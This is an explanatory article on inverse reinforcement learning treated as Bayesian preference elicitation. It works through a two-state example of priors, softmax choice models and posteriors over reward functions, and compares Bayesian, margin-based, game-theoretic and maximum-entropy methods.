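# Inverse reinforcement learning as Bayesian preference elicitation: what behaviour can reveal about an agent's values

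## What does it mean to infer an agent's values from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent values from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify its preferences by hand (surveyed in Arora and Doshi, 2018). The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the program has to find good behaviour. In chess, for example, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the program learns which moves to make by playing. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward.

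The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to an introduction on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. One of his motives was that people and animals have no visible reward function, so anyone who wants to know their goals must reconstruct it. Economists had been doing something very similar for longer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert drivers in traffic. In each case, the data include situations and decisions but not the reward. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences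 from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, used decision theory to treat the problem as a case of preference elicitation, the statistical study of what a decision maker prefers and by how much. Their observer starts with probabilities over what the agent might value and updates them based on what the agent does. A very small example can introduce the vocabulary for sequential decisions that this idea requires.

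### A world with two states

Suppose an agent is in a world with two states, A and B. A state describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. At each step the agent takes one of two actions, "stay" or "switch". The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. In this world the transitions are certain. Staying leaves the agent where it is, and switching moves it to the other state. Earlier events don't affect the transitions.

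The agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each state. Its reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and serves as the formal stand-in for what the agent values. An observer who does not know the reward function might consider three hypotheses:

- "Likes B": the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step begun in B, whichever action it takes, and 0 for each step begun in A.
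- "Likes A": the same with the two states exchanged.
- "Indifferent": the reward is 0 everywhere.

Most agents care about later rewards as well as the present one. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. From a given moment on, an agent that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so forth obtains a total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

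In the example γ = 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. The states, actions, transitions, reward function and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis present the discounted sum as one of many possible assumptions about the form of an agent's utility. In their example, an agent collects gold coins in a maze full of traps, and its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not. Adding up a fixed reward for each coin would misrepresent this agent's utility.

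What matters for choice is the Q-value of an action: the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Rawat and Rust give the standard equation for it, which in the notation used here is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward function and T the transition function. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of acting optimally from the next state.

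Under "likes B", an agent in B does best to stay there forever, which yields 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so staying in B has a Q-value of 2. Switching in A gives no immediate reward but puts the agent in B one step later, so its Q-value is half of 2, or 1. Staying in A also gives no immediate reward and leaves the agent in A, where the highest Q-value is 1, so its Q-value is half of that, or 0.5. Switching in B gives a reward of 1 for the step begun in B and then leaves the agent in A, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Under "likes A", the Q-values are the same with A and B swapped.

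| Hypothesis | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes B | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Likes A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The inverse problem

The reasoning so far goes from reward to behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They distinguished between an observer who knows the agent's entire policy and one who has only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. They regarded trajectories as the more realistic case, so the example uses one. The demonstrator, as the literature calls the observed agent, starts in A, switches to B, and then stays there for two steps.

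These three choices suggest that the agent likes B, but they do not prove it. Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Amin, Jiang and Singh responded in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) by letting the observer choose further tasks for the demonstrator.

An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same surroundings can copy the policy without inferring a reward function. The reward function becomes useful when the surroundings change. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in the two-state world, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it in place. An observer who copies the old policy, "switch in A, stay in B", will get stuck in A, but one who knows that the demonstrator likes B can work out the new best actions.

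Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has seldom varied it, so past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the market would behave under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. Predicting the effects of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions, is a similar problem. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), knowing the investors' policy is not enough, and one also has to know their preferences for trading. These forecasts depend on inferring the right preferences,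 since a reward function that fits the old data but is wrong may mispredict behaviour under a new tax.

### Orderings, gambles and utilities

Preference elicitation is an older discipline than inverse reinforcement learning. According to Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, it rests on the assumptions that the decision maker orders events by preference and chooses among gambles by expected utility.

A preference in this sense is a particular agent's ranking of X above Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the properties that theorists usually require of preferences. Completeness means that for any two items the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector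 who prefers the first of three stamps to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. If the collector will pay 10 cents each time to swap a stamp for one they prefer, then after three swaps they hold the original stamp again and are 30 cents poorer.

Given both properties, we can normally assign each item a number so that a preferred item always has the higher number. These numbers are called ordinal utilities because only their order has meaning.

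Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume only a partial ordering, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. A reward function ranks every pair, since any two numbers can be compared. To take one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An observer who describes that person by a single utility function will still rank the two. An observer who assigns probabilities to several utility functions can express doubt about the ranking, but still assumes that there is one.

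When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice depends on the distances between their utilities as well as their order. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, and leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

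Gambles make these distances measurable. On the first set of numbers, the walker would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes. On the second set, the walker would be indifferent when the gamble gave a one in three chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. An analyst can therefore locate the middle outcome between the other two by varying the odds until the walker has no preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any preferences over lotteries that satisfy certain axioms have a utility function of this kind, and that it is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change any choices.

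An analyst can gather evidence about a decision maker's preferences by posing queries or by observing choices the decision maker makes anyway. Researchers who study customers and users often pose queries and try to pick the most informative ones. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead estimate preferences from given behaviour in a given environment, without addressing how to choose queries.

The expected utility hypothesis holds up better as a norm than as a description of how people choose. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the hypothesis's rivals, calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though infinite values, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion all pose problems for it. An observer who infers values from choices, however, needs the hypothesis to describe behaviour accurately, and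 in many real situations it predicts people's decisions wrongly. These errors need not discredit the norm, but they distort the values the observer infers.

### Revealed preference

Economists call the inference from choices to preferences "revealed preference". *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes it as an approach in consumer theory that starts from observed choices instead of taking preferences or utility as given. A consumer who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the approach in 1938, also wanted to define preference as choice, which would have removed mental states from economics. Most economists have not accepted that definition.

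The approach includes a test of whether a consumer maximises any utility function. A shopper might buy two coffees in a week when a coffee costs 2 and a tea costs 1, then two teas in a week when the prices are reversed. Each week the shopper spends 4, when two of the other drink would have cost 2. If more of either drink is always better, the first purchase implies that the shopper prefers two coffees to two teas, and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function can account for both.

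Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases contains no contradictions of this sort, including longer cycles of them, then some utility function that rises with every good accounts for all the purchases, and one can construct it from the data. Many other utility functions will fit equally well, since any increasing transformation of one that fits also fits. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains the theorem and applies it to radar systems that adapt to their targets. Because so many utility functions fit, Krishnamurthy regards a single best estimate as useless and works with the whole set of them.

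Classical inverse reinforcement learning has no counterpart to this test. Ng and Russell assume that the behaviour is optimal, whereas an analyst using Afriat's theorem first checks whether the data are consistent with maximisation. But the basic test gives only a yes or a no, and a shopper who makes one mistake in a thousand purchases can fail it.

A utility function can represent a shopper's choices even if the shopper doesn't have one in any deeper sense, as several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have argued. An agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented, with different degrees of belief, as failing to maximise it. One reply is to stipulate that having certain utilities just means having the corresponding preferences. That is probably good enough for forecasting the demand for cars. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants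 to act on the agent's behalf, because that person needs to know what the agent cares about, which may not be the same as a convenient summary of past choices.

### Choices with delayed consequences

A shopper's choice ends with the purchase, but each action an agent takes in a Markov decision process also affects the situation in which it must choose next. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis see this as the main difference between their problem and user modelling, where people choose between static options.

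In the two-state world, under "likes B", the agent in A receives a reward of 0 whether it stays or switches. An analyst who looked only at immediate rewards would expect it to be indifferent and could not explain why it switches. The agent switches because being in B will bring rewards from the next step on.

In economics, the remedy goes back to John Rust's 1987 work, which extended Daniel McFadden's earlier models of one-off choices. In these one-off models, a person picks the option with the largest sum of reward and a private random shock. Rawat and Rust show that, under suitable assumptions about the shocks, the sequential problem has the same form, with a Q-value that allows for future shocks in place of the immediate reward. Economists call these sequential models dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves that a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning is, with suitable scaling,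 the same probabilistic model.

To get from rewards to Q-values, the observer needs the transition function and the discount factor, strictly speaking as the agent sees them. If the agent had γ = 0 and so cared only about the present step, both actions would tie in both states under all three hypotheses, and the observer could learn nothing from its choices. If the agent wrongly believed that the switch was broken, it might stay in A even though it preferred B. Economists often rule out such errors by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the simplest version of their model, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis likewise treat the environment and the discount factor as known, but they note that one could put a prior on both.

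Inferring an agent's values is also meant to help improve on its behaviour, as well as describe its preferences. A demonstrator may act badly by its own standards. An observer who has recovered its reward function can then compute a policy that serves the demonstrator's preferences better than its own policy does, which faithful copying would not achieve.

### Bayes' rule

It remains to say how the observer should weigh one reward function against another. Ramachandran and Amir had shown in 2007 how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions, and had mentioned preference elicitation as a case in which the reward is worth knowing for its own sake. The tool is Bayes' rule. With R for a reward function and D for the observed states and actions, it reads

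P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the reward prior, the observer's probability for R before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the probability of the observed behaviour if R is the agent's reward function. Dividing their product by P(D), so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1, gives the posterior P(R | D). A candidate reward function becomes more probable to the extent that it made the observed behaviour more likely than the other candidates did.

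We assume for now that the demonstrator never makes a mistake and tosses a fair coin whenever two actions are equally good. It switched in A and then stayed in B twice. An agent that likes B was certain to do this, and an agent that likes A would have made the opposite choice each time. An indifferent agent would have done it with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. If the observer began by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third, "likes B" now has a probability of 8/9, "indifferent" 1/9 and "likes A" zero. These results depend on the starting probabilities. An observer who began with 0.8 on "indifferent" and 0.1 on each of the others would now consider "likes B" and "indifferent" equally probable.

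The assumption that the demonstrator never makes mistakes matters even more. If it had switched on its last step in B, that single action, with a Q-value of 1.5 instead of 2, would have reduced the probability of "likes B" to zero and raised that of "indifferent" to one. No later behaviour could then have raised the probability of "likes B" above zero. Real agents do make mistakes, so P(D | R) has to come from a model of choice that allows for them. The reward function doesn't specify how values lead to choices, so the observer has to supply that model.

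## How does preference elicitation turn the problem into Bayesian inference?

The observer still needs P(D | R), the probability of the demonstrator's behaviour if R is its reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis build it in two stages. The first gives the probability that an agent with a given reward function follows each policy, and the second gives the probability that an agent following a given policy takes each action. The observer doesn't know the reward function or the policy, so it assigns probabilities to both.

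### The joint prior

In the basic model, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition function and the discount factor, but cannot see the demonstrator's reward function R or policy π. ξ(R) now denotes the reward prior. The choice model, ψ(π | R), gives the probability that an agent with reward function R follows policy π. The policy and the environment produce the states and actions that the observer records.

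Multiplying the two distributions gives the joint prior, the observer's probability for each pair of a reward function and a policy:

φ(π, R) = ψ(π | R) × ξ(R)

This form applies to a finite list of candidates. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis state it with integrals, which also cover continuous ranges of rewards and policies.

Writing the joint prior as a product assumes nothing about the agent, because any joint distribution over two unknowns factorises in this way. The companion paper *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) also develops the opposite factorisation, into a prior over policies and a distribution over reward functions given the policy. The assumptions about the agent are in ψ. If ψ gives all its weight to optimal policies, the demonstrator never makes mistakes. If ψ is the same for every reward function, values have no influence on behaviour,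 and the observer's posterior will equal the prior however long the demonstration lasts.

### Lemma 1

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis derive the posterior for any ξ and ψ. Suppose the observer has recorded the states and actions s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ, and the demonstrator's policy is reactive, which means that the probabilities of its actions depend only on the present state. Their Lemma 1 is then, for a finite list of candidates,

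ξ(R | D) = ξ(R) × L(R) / Σ ξ(R′) × L(R′)

L(R) = Σ ψ(π | R) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

The sum in the first line runs over all candidate reward functions R′, and the sum in the second over all policies π. The probabilities of the observed transitions do not appear.

The proof starts from the probability of the whole record under a known policy. The environment supplies the first state, the agent acts, the environment supplies the next state, and so on, which gives

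P(D | π) = T(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) × π(aₙ | sₙ)

where T(s₁) is the probability of starting in s₁. Let c be the product of all the factors in T. It depends on the recorded states and actions and on the environment, but not on R or π. The reward function affects the record only through the policy, so P(D | R) is the average of P(D | π) over policies, weighted by ψ(π | R). Since c is the same for every policy, it comes out of the average, leaving P(D | R) = c × L(R). Bayes' rule then puts c in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, where it cancels.

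If the switch in the two-state world worked only nine times out of ten, the demonstrator's one successful switch would multiply the probability of the record by 0.9 under all three hypotheses. This factor would not favour any of them, because the agent's values don't affect which state follows an action. The transition function still matters for the inference, because an agent that plans ahead takes it into account when choosing its policy. An unreliable switch would change the Q-values, which would in turn change ψ.

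The average over policies in L(R) is called a marginal likelihood. It weights how well each policy fits the record by the probability that an agent with reward function R would follow that policy. A policy that fits perfectly therefore adds little to the average if such an agent would seldom follow it.

### Softmax choice

To get numbers out of the lemma, the observer has to choose a particular ψ. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use softmax choice, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

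π(a | s) = exp(η × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(η × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The inverse temperature η sets how reliably the agent chooses better actions. At η = 0 it chooses at random, and as η grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(η × d), where d is the difference between their Q-values. The agent is therefore less likely to choose the worse action when the difference is larger. Adding the same number to both Q-values doesn't change the odds.

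In the two-state world, under "likes B", switching in A has a Q-value of 1 against 0.5 for staying, and staying in B has 2 against 1.5 for switching. The difference is 0.5 in both states. If η = 2, the odds in favour of the better action are exp(1), or about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 0.731. The demonstrator switched in A and then stayed in B twice, so each of its three choices has probability 0.731 under "likes B", 0.269 under "likes A" and 0.5 under "indifferent". The whole record has probability

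- 0.731³ ≈ 0.391 under "likes B",
- 0.269³ ≈ 0.019 under "likes A",
- 0.5³ = 0.125 under "indifferent".

With equal priors, dividing each number by their sum of 0.535 gives posteriors of about 0.73, 0.04 and 0.23.

"Likes A" now keeps a small probability, whereas it had none when the demonstrator was assumed never to err. A single surprising action also shifts the posteriors less. If the demonstrator had switched on its last step in B, the posteriors would be 0.45 for "likes B", 0.16 for "likes A" and 0.39 for "indifferent". Further steps in B could then restore the observer's confidence in "likes B".

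The randomness in softmax choice need not represent mistakes. In most decision problems one action in each state is strictly best, so an agent that maximises reward has no reason to randomise. Rawat and Rust say that economists explain irregular behaviour by supposing that the agent knows more about the situation than the observer does. A driver who takes the slower road may have heard about an accident on the other one. Under suitable assumptions, private information of this kind also produces softmax probabilities. Unlike the economists' models, the 2011 formula uses Q-values that assume the agent will act optimally from the next step on, even though the agent will keep choosing by softmax.

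### An unknown inverse temperature

An observer seldom knows how reliably the demonstrator chooses, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis place a prior on η as well. Given a reward function, each value of η determines exactly one softmax policy, so a prior on η is enough to specify ψ. They use a Gamma distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. In their tests both of its parameters are 1, which gives the density exp(−η), with a mean of 1. Larger values of η are therefore possible but increasingly improbable.

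In the example, the probability of the record under "likes B" is now the cubed choice probability averaged over all values of η, weighted by this density, which is exactly 1/4. Under "likes A" the average is about 0.068. Under "indifferent" it is still 1/8, because an agent whose Q-values are all equal chooses each option with probability 1/2 whatever its η. The table shows the posteriors under the three assumptions about choice, for the actual record and for the one in which the demonstrator switches on its last step.

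| Assumption about choice | Last action in B | Likes B | Likes A | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Stay | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Softmax, η = 2 | Stay | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Softmax, η unknown | Stay | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| No mistakes | Switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax, η = 2 | Switch | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Softmax, η unknown | Switch | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The effect of averaging is easiest to see in "likes A". An agent that likes A fits the actual record best if η = 0, when it chooses at random and produces the record with probability 1/8. An observer who looked only at the best fit would therefore find "likes A" and "indifferent" equally good explanations. Averaging makes "likes A" less probable, because most agents that like A would choose better than at random and be less likely to produce this record.

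The observer also learns about η. If the demonstrator likes B, its three choices were correct, and the expected value of η rises from 1 to about 1.5. If it likes A, all three were mistakes, and the expected value falls to about 0.5. The posterior therefore covers pairs of values and reliability, since the demonstrator may like B and choose fairly well, or like A and choose badly.

This learning depends on the order of multiplying and averaging. Lemma 1 multiplies the probabilities of all the choices under one policy and then averages over policies, since a single policy produced the whole record. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) also uses an exponential prior for the inverse temperature, but one of its two methods averages the probability of each choice separately and then multiplies the averages. This in effect assumes that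 the agent draws a new η at every step, so its early choices carry no information about how reliable its later ones will be. The posteriors in the example would then be 0.56, 0.14 and 0.30. The difference is slight with only three choices but can become large in a long record.

### Inferring the rewards the agent received

So far a reward function has assigned a fixed number to each action in each state. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis let rewards be random, so the reward function gives a probability distribution over rewards for each state and action. In their tests the agent receives either 1 or 0, and the reward function sets the probability of a 1. Their second model, the reward-augmented model, also treats the sequence of rewards the agent received as unknown. The observer then obtains a posterior over reward functions, policies and reward sequences.

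Suppose that under "likes B" each step that starts in B brings a reward of 2 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. The expected reward for each such step is still 1, so the Q-values and the posteriors stay the same. With η = 2, the observer gives "likes B" a probability of 0.73, so the probability it gives to the demonstrator having received a reward on its second step is 0.73 × ½ ≈ 0.37.

The observer gets this number from the assumed distribution of rewards, and the demonstrator's actions cannot confirm it. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward acts the same way whether B brings 1 for certain or 2 half of the time. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations from such an agent contain information only about the expected reward. The extra unknown doesn't improve the inference about values either.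 In the 2011 model, the agent's policy doesn't respond to the rewards it happens to receive, so summing over all possible reward sequences gives back the posterior of the basic model. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis recommend the augmented model when the reward sequence is the main quantity of interest, but acknowledge that it needs a strong assumption about how rewards are distributed.

### What the modeller has to supply

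Once the observer has settled on ξ, ψ and the environment, the rules of probability determine the rest of the calculation. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the choices, averages over policies and divides by the total. These rules don't determine which ξ or ψ to use. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each model of the expert results in a different likelihood. This makes the framework general, but a poor model of the expert's choices will yield a posterior that looks just as precise as one from a good model.

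The reward prior has to set a scale, because doubling every reward and halving the inverse temperature η leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish an agent that cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one that cares less but chooses carefully. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), identifying η requires a known reward function for calibration. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014) use flat priors on both the reward function and η, so they treat η as a free parameter that they can set to any positive value. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead require the rewards of all states to add up to 1, which separates the reward function from η. That requirement is a convention about units, however, and it excludes an agent that is indifferent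 because every reward is zero.

The softmax form of ψ is also optional. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call such a parametric form "rather awkward and hard to justify" and propose a prior on how close the policy comes to being optimal. One problem is that softmax leaves out many plausible policies. In the two-state world, under "likes B", it allows only policies that choose the better action equally often in both states, so an agent that is careful in B and careless in A has probability zero.

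Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can take three routes to work and has taken the same suboptimal route four days running. A softmax model with a known reward function and a fixed η still predicts the best route for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent. Putting a prior on η would not help much, since the observer would only conclude that the commuter is unreliable. Laidlaw and Dragan instead make ψ a distribution over all policies, in which a policy's probability grows exponentially with its total expected reward. After seeing the commuter take one route for four days, the observer gives more probability to policies that favour it. They tested the model on people playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with the reward function given. It predicted the players' actions far better than softmax did,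 and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. They did not use it to infer rewards, though they expect it would improve such inferences.

The assumption of discounted rewards can also be replaced, but this takes more work. In the earlier maze example, the agent's utility is the logarithm of the coins it carries out, or zero if it never gets out. Suppose it is at the exit, and a nearby chamber holds three more coins and a trap that it would escape half of the time. With 2 coins in hand, leaving gives a utility of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and trying for more gives an expected utility of ½ × ln 5 ≈ 0.80, so it should try. With 10 coins, leaving gives 2.30 and trying gives ½ × ln 13 ≈ 1.28, so it should leave. The best action at the exit depends on how many coins the agent already has, and a policy based only on the agent's position cannot represent this.

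Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study agents of this kind, which maximise the expected utility of their total reward. Including the total so far in the state makes the policy reactive again, but they warn that the number of states may then grow exponentially with the length of the task. They also prove that if the transitions are certain, every utility function that always increases with total reward gives the same optimal policies. The proof of Lemma 1 still holds when each action depends on the whole history, because the factors in π become longer but those in T still contain neither the reward function nor the policy, so they cancel as before.

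### An unknown discount factor or environment

A Bayesian observer who doesn't know the discount factor can give it a prior and infer it along with the reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report promising preliminary results with this approach. How much the data can reveal about the discount factor depends on the environment. In the two-state world, the Q-values of the better and the worse action differ by γ under "likes B", so the choice probabilities depend only on the product η × γ. An agent with η = 2 and γ = 0.5 therefore behaves the same as a more patient but less reliable one with η = 1.25 and γ = 0.8, and only the prior can make one description more probable than the other.

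An observer can learn more from other environments or from several demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but discount the future differently, such as clinicians who wean patients more or less aggressively, and finds that in many applications one can identify both the reward function and the discount factors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), the observer is given the reward function and infers how the agent discounts from the moments when it switches actions, since the two actions must then be equally valuable to it.

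If the environment is unknown, we need a prior over transition functions. The factors in T no longer cancel, because they differ between candidate environments. A successful switch, for example, is evidence that the switch is reliable. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues therefore put the transition probabilities back into the likelihood when they infer the environment and the rewards together. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis expect little difficulty in maintaining a belief about the environment, but they think it is harder to compute the best policy for someone who is unsure which environment they are in.

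The demonstrator may also be wrong about the environment, like the agent that stays in A because it thinks the switch is broken. The observer then has to infer the demonstrator's beliefs as well as its values. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate both at once in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a prior on how accurate the expert's model of the environment is. An observer who sees only that the demonstrator stays in A has to rely on the prior to decide whether the demonstrator likes A or thinks the switch is broken.

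## How does this generalise earlier ways of inferring rewards?

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis say their formulation generalises the Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. They also compare it with three methods that return a single answer instead of a posterior. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so each of these three methods needs a way to choose among them.

### The reward function with the widest margin

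*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell) described the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim) restates the condition for belonging to this set: in no state would the agent gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. A constant reward function always meets this condition, because the agent gets the same reward whatever it does.

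Ng and Russell use a linear program to pick one member of the set. Under linear constraints, it maximises the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one, summed over the states. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), they also limit the size of the rewards and subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

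In the two-state world, write x for the reward in A and y for the reward in B. The policy "switch in A, stay in B" is optimal whenever y ≥ x. The gap is (y − x)/2 in each state, so the program maximises y − x − λ(|x| + |y|). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the solution is x = −1 and y = 1 when λ is below 1, and x = y = 0 when λ is above 1. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether we infer that the demonstrator likes B or is indifferent depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

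The program also needs the demonstrator's whole policy and assumes this policy is optimal. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the policy is hard to estimate in states the demonstrator rarely visits, and that in some environments every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap to maximise.

### A policy that is good for any weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, look for a good policy without estimating a reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and that the observer knows which features are desirable. The weights are unknown, but they are never negative and add up to 1. An apprentice chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make that policy perform worst compared with the demonstrator's. The apprentice tries to do as well as possible in this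 worst case.

Suppose the demonstrator scores 0.3 on one feature and 0.5 on another, and another policy scores 0.4 and 0.7. The other policy is better by at least 0.1 whatever the weights. The largest such margin the apprentice can guarantee is the value of the game, which is never negative. Syed and Schapire prove that, with high probability, their algorithm returns a mixture of policies worth at least as much as the demonstrator's policy plus the value of the game, minus an error that shrinks with more data and computation. The weights the algorithm computes are the opponent's choices, so they don't estimate what the demonstrator values.

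How much the apprentice can gain depends on the features. In their tests, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used one feature per state, the discounted time spent there. The total discounted time is the same for every policy, so an apprentice that spends more time than the demonstrator in one state must spend less in another, and the opponent can then put all the weight on that other state. The value of the game is therefore zero, and the apprentice's best strategy is to match the demonstrator's time in each state.

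### Probabilities over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe rewards as weighted sums of features. They choose the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy while matching the demonstrator's average feature totals. This distribution favours no path more than the match requires. If each action's outcome is certain, a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. The result is one set of weights and one stochastic policy.

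Ziebart and colleagues object to softmax choice based on Q-values, which they attribute to Ramachandran and Amir. Suppose there are three equally good routes, and two of them begin on the same road. The two roads at the first fork have equal Q-values, so the softmax model gives each a probability of one half. The route with its own road therefore gets 50 percent, and the two that share a road get 25 percent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route one third. The objection also applies to Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's 2011 softmax formula, which uses the same Q-values.

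Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the most probable route in the maximum entropy model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real route, compared with 77.3 percent for the softmax model. The improvement was statistically significant but small enough that softmax over Q-values remains a usable approximation for drivers.

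The 2008 method handles random transitions poorly. To keep the computation manageable, it weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards of the paths that follow it. An action that brings 4 or 0 with equal probability gets a weight of (e⁴ + 1)/2 ≈ 27.8, while one that brings 2 for certain gets e² ≈ 7.4. The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 79 percent of the time, although both actions have the same expected reward. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed this distortion by letting each action depend only on what the agent has already observed, which gives the two actions equal probabilities.

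The 2010 method again uses a softmax policy, but over "soft" Q-values, where the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated Q-values instead of its largest Q-value. A place with two equally good roads onward is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than a place with only one, so each of the three routes again has probability one third. In the two-state world, both states offer the same two moves, so their values rise equally and the choice probabilities stay the same.

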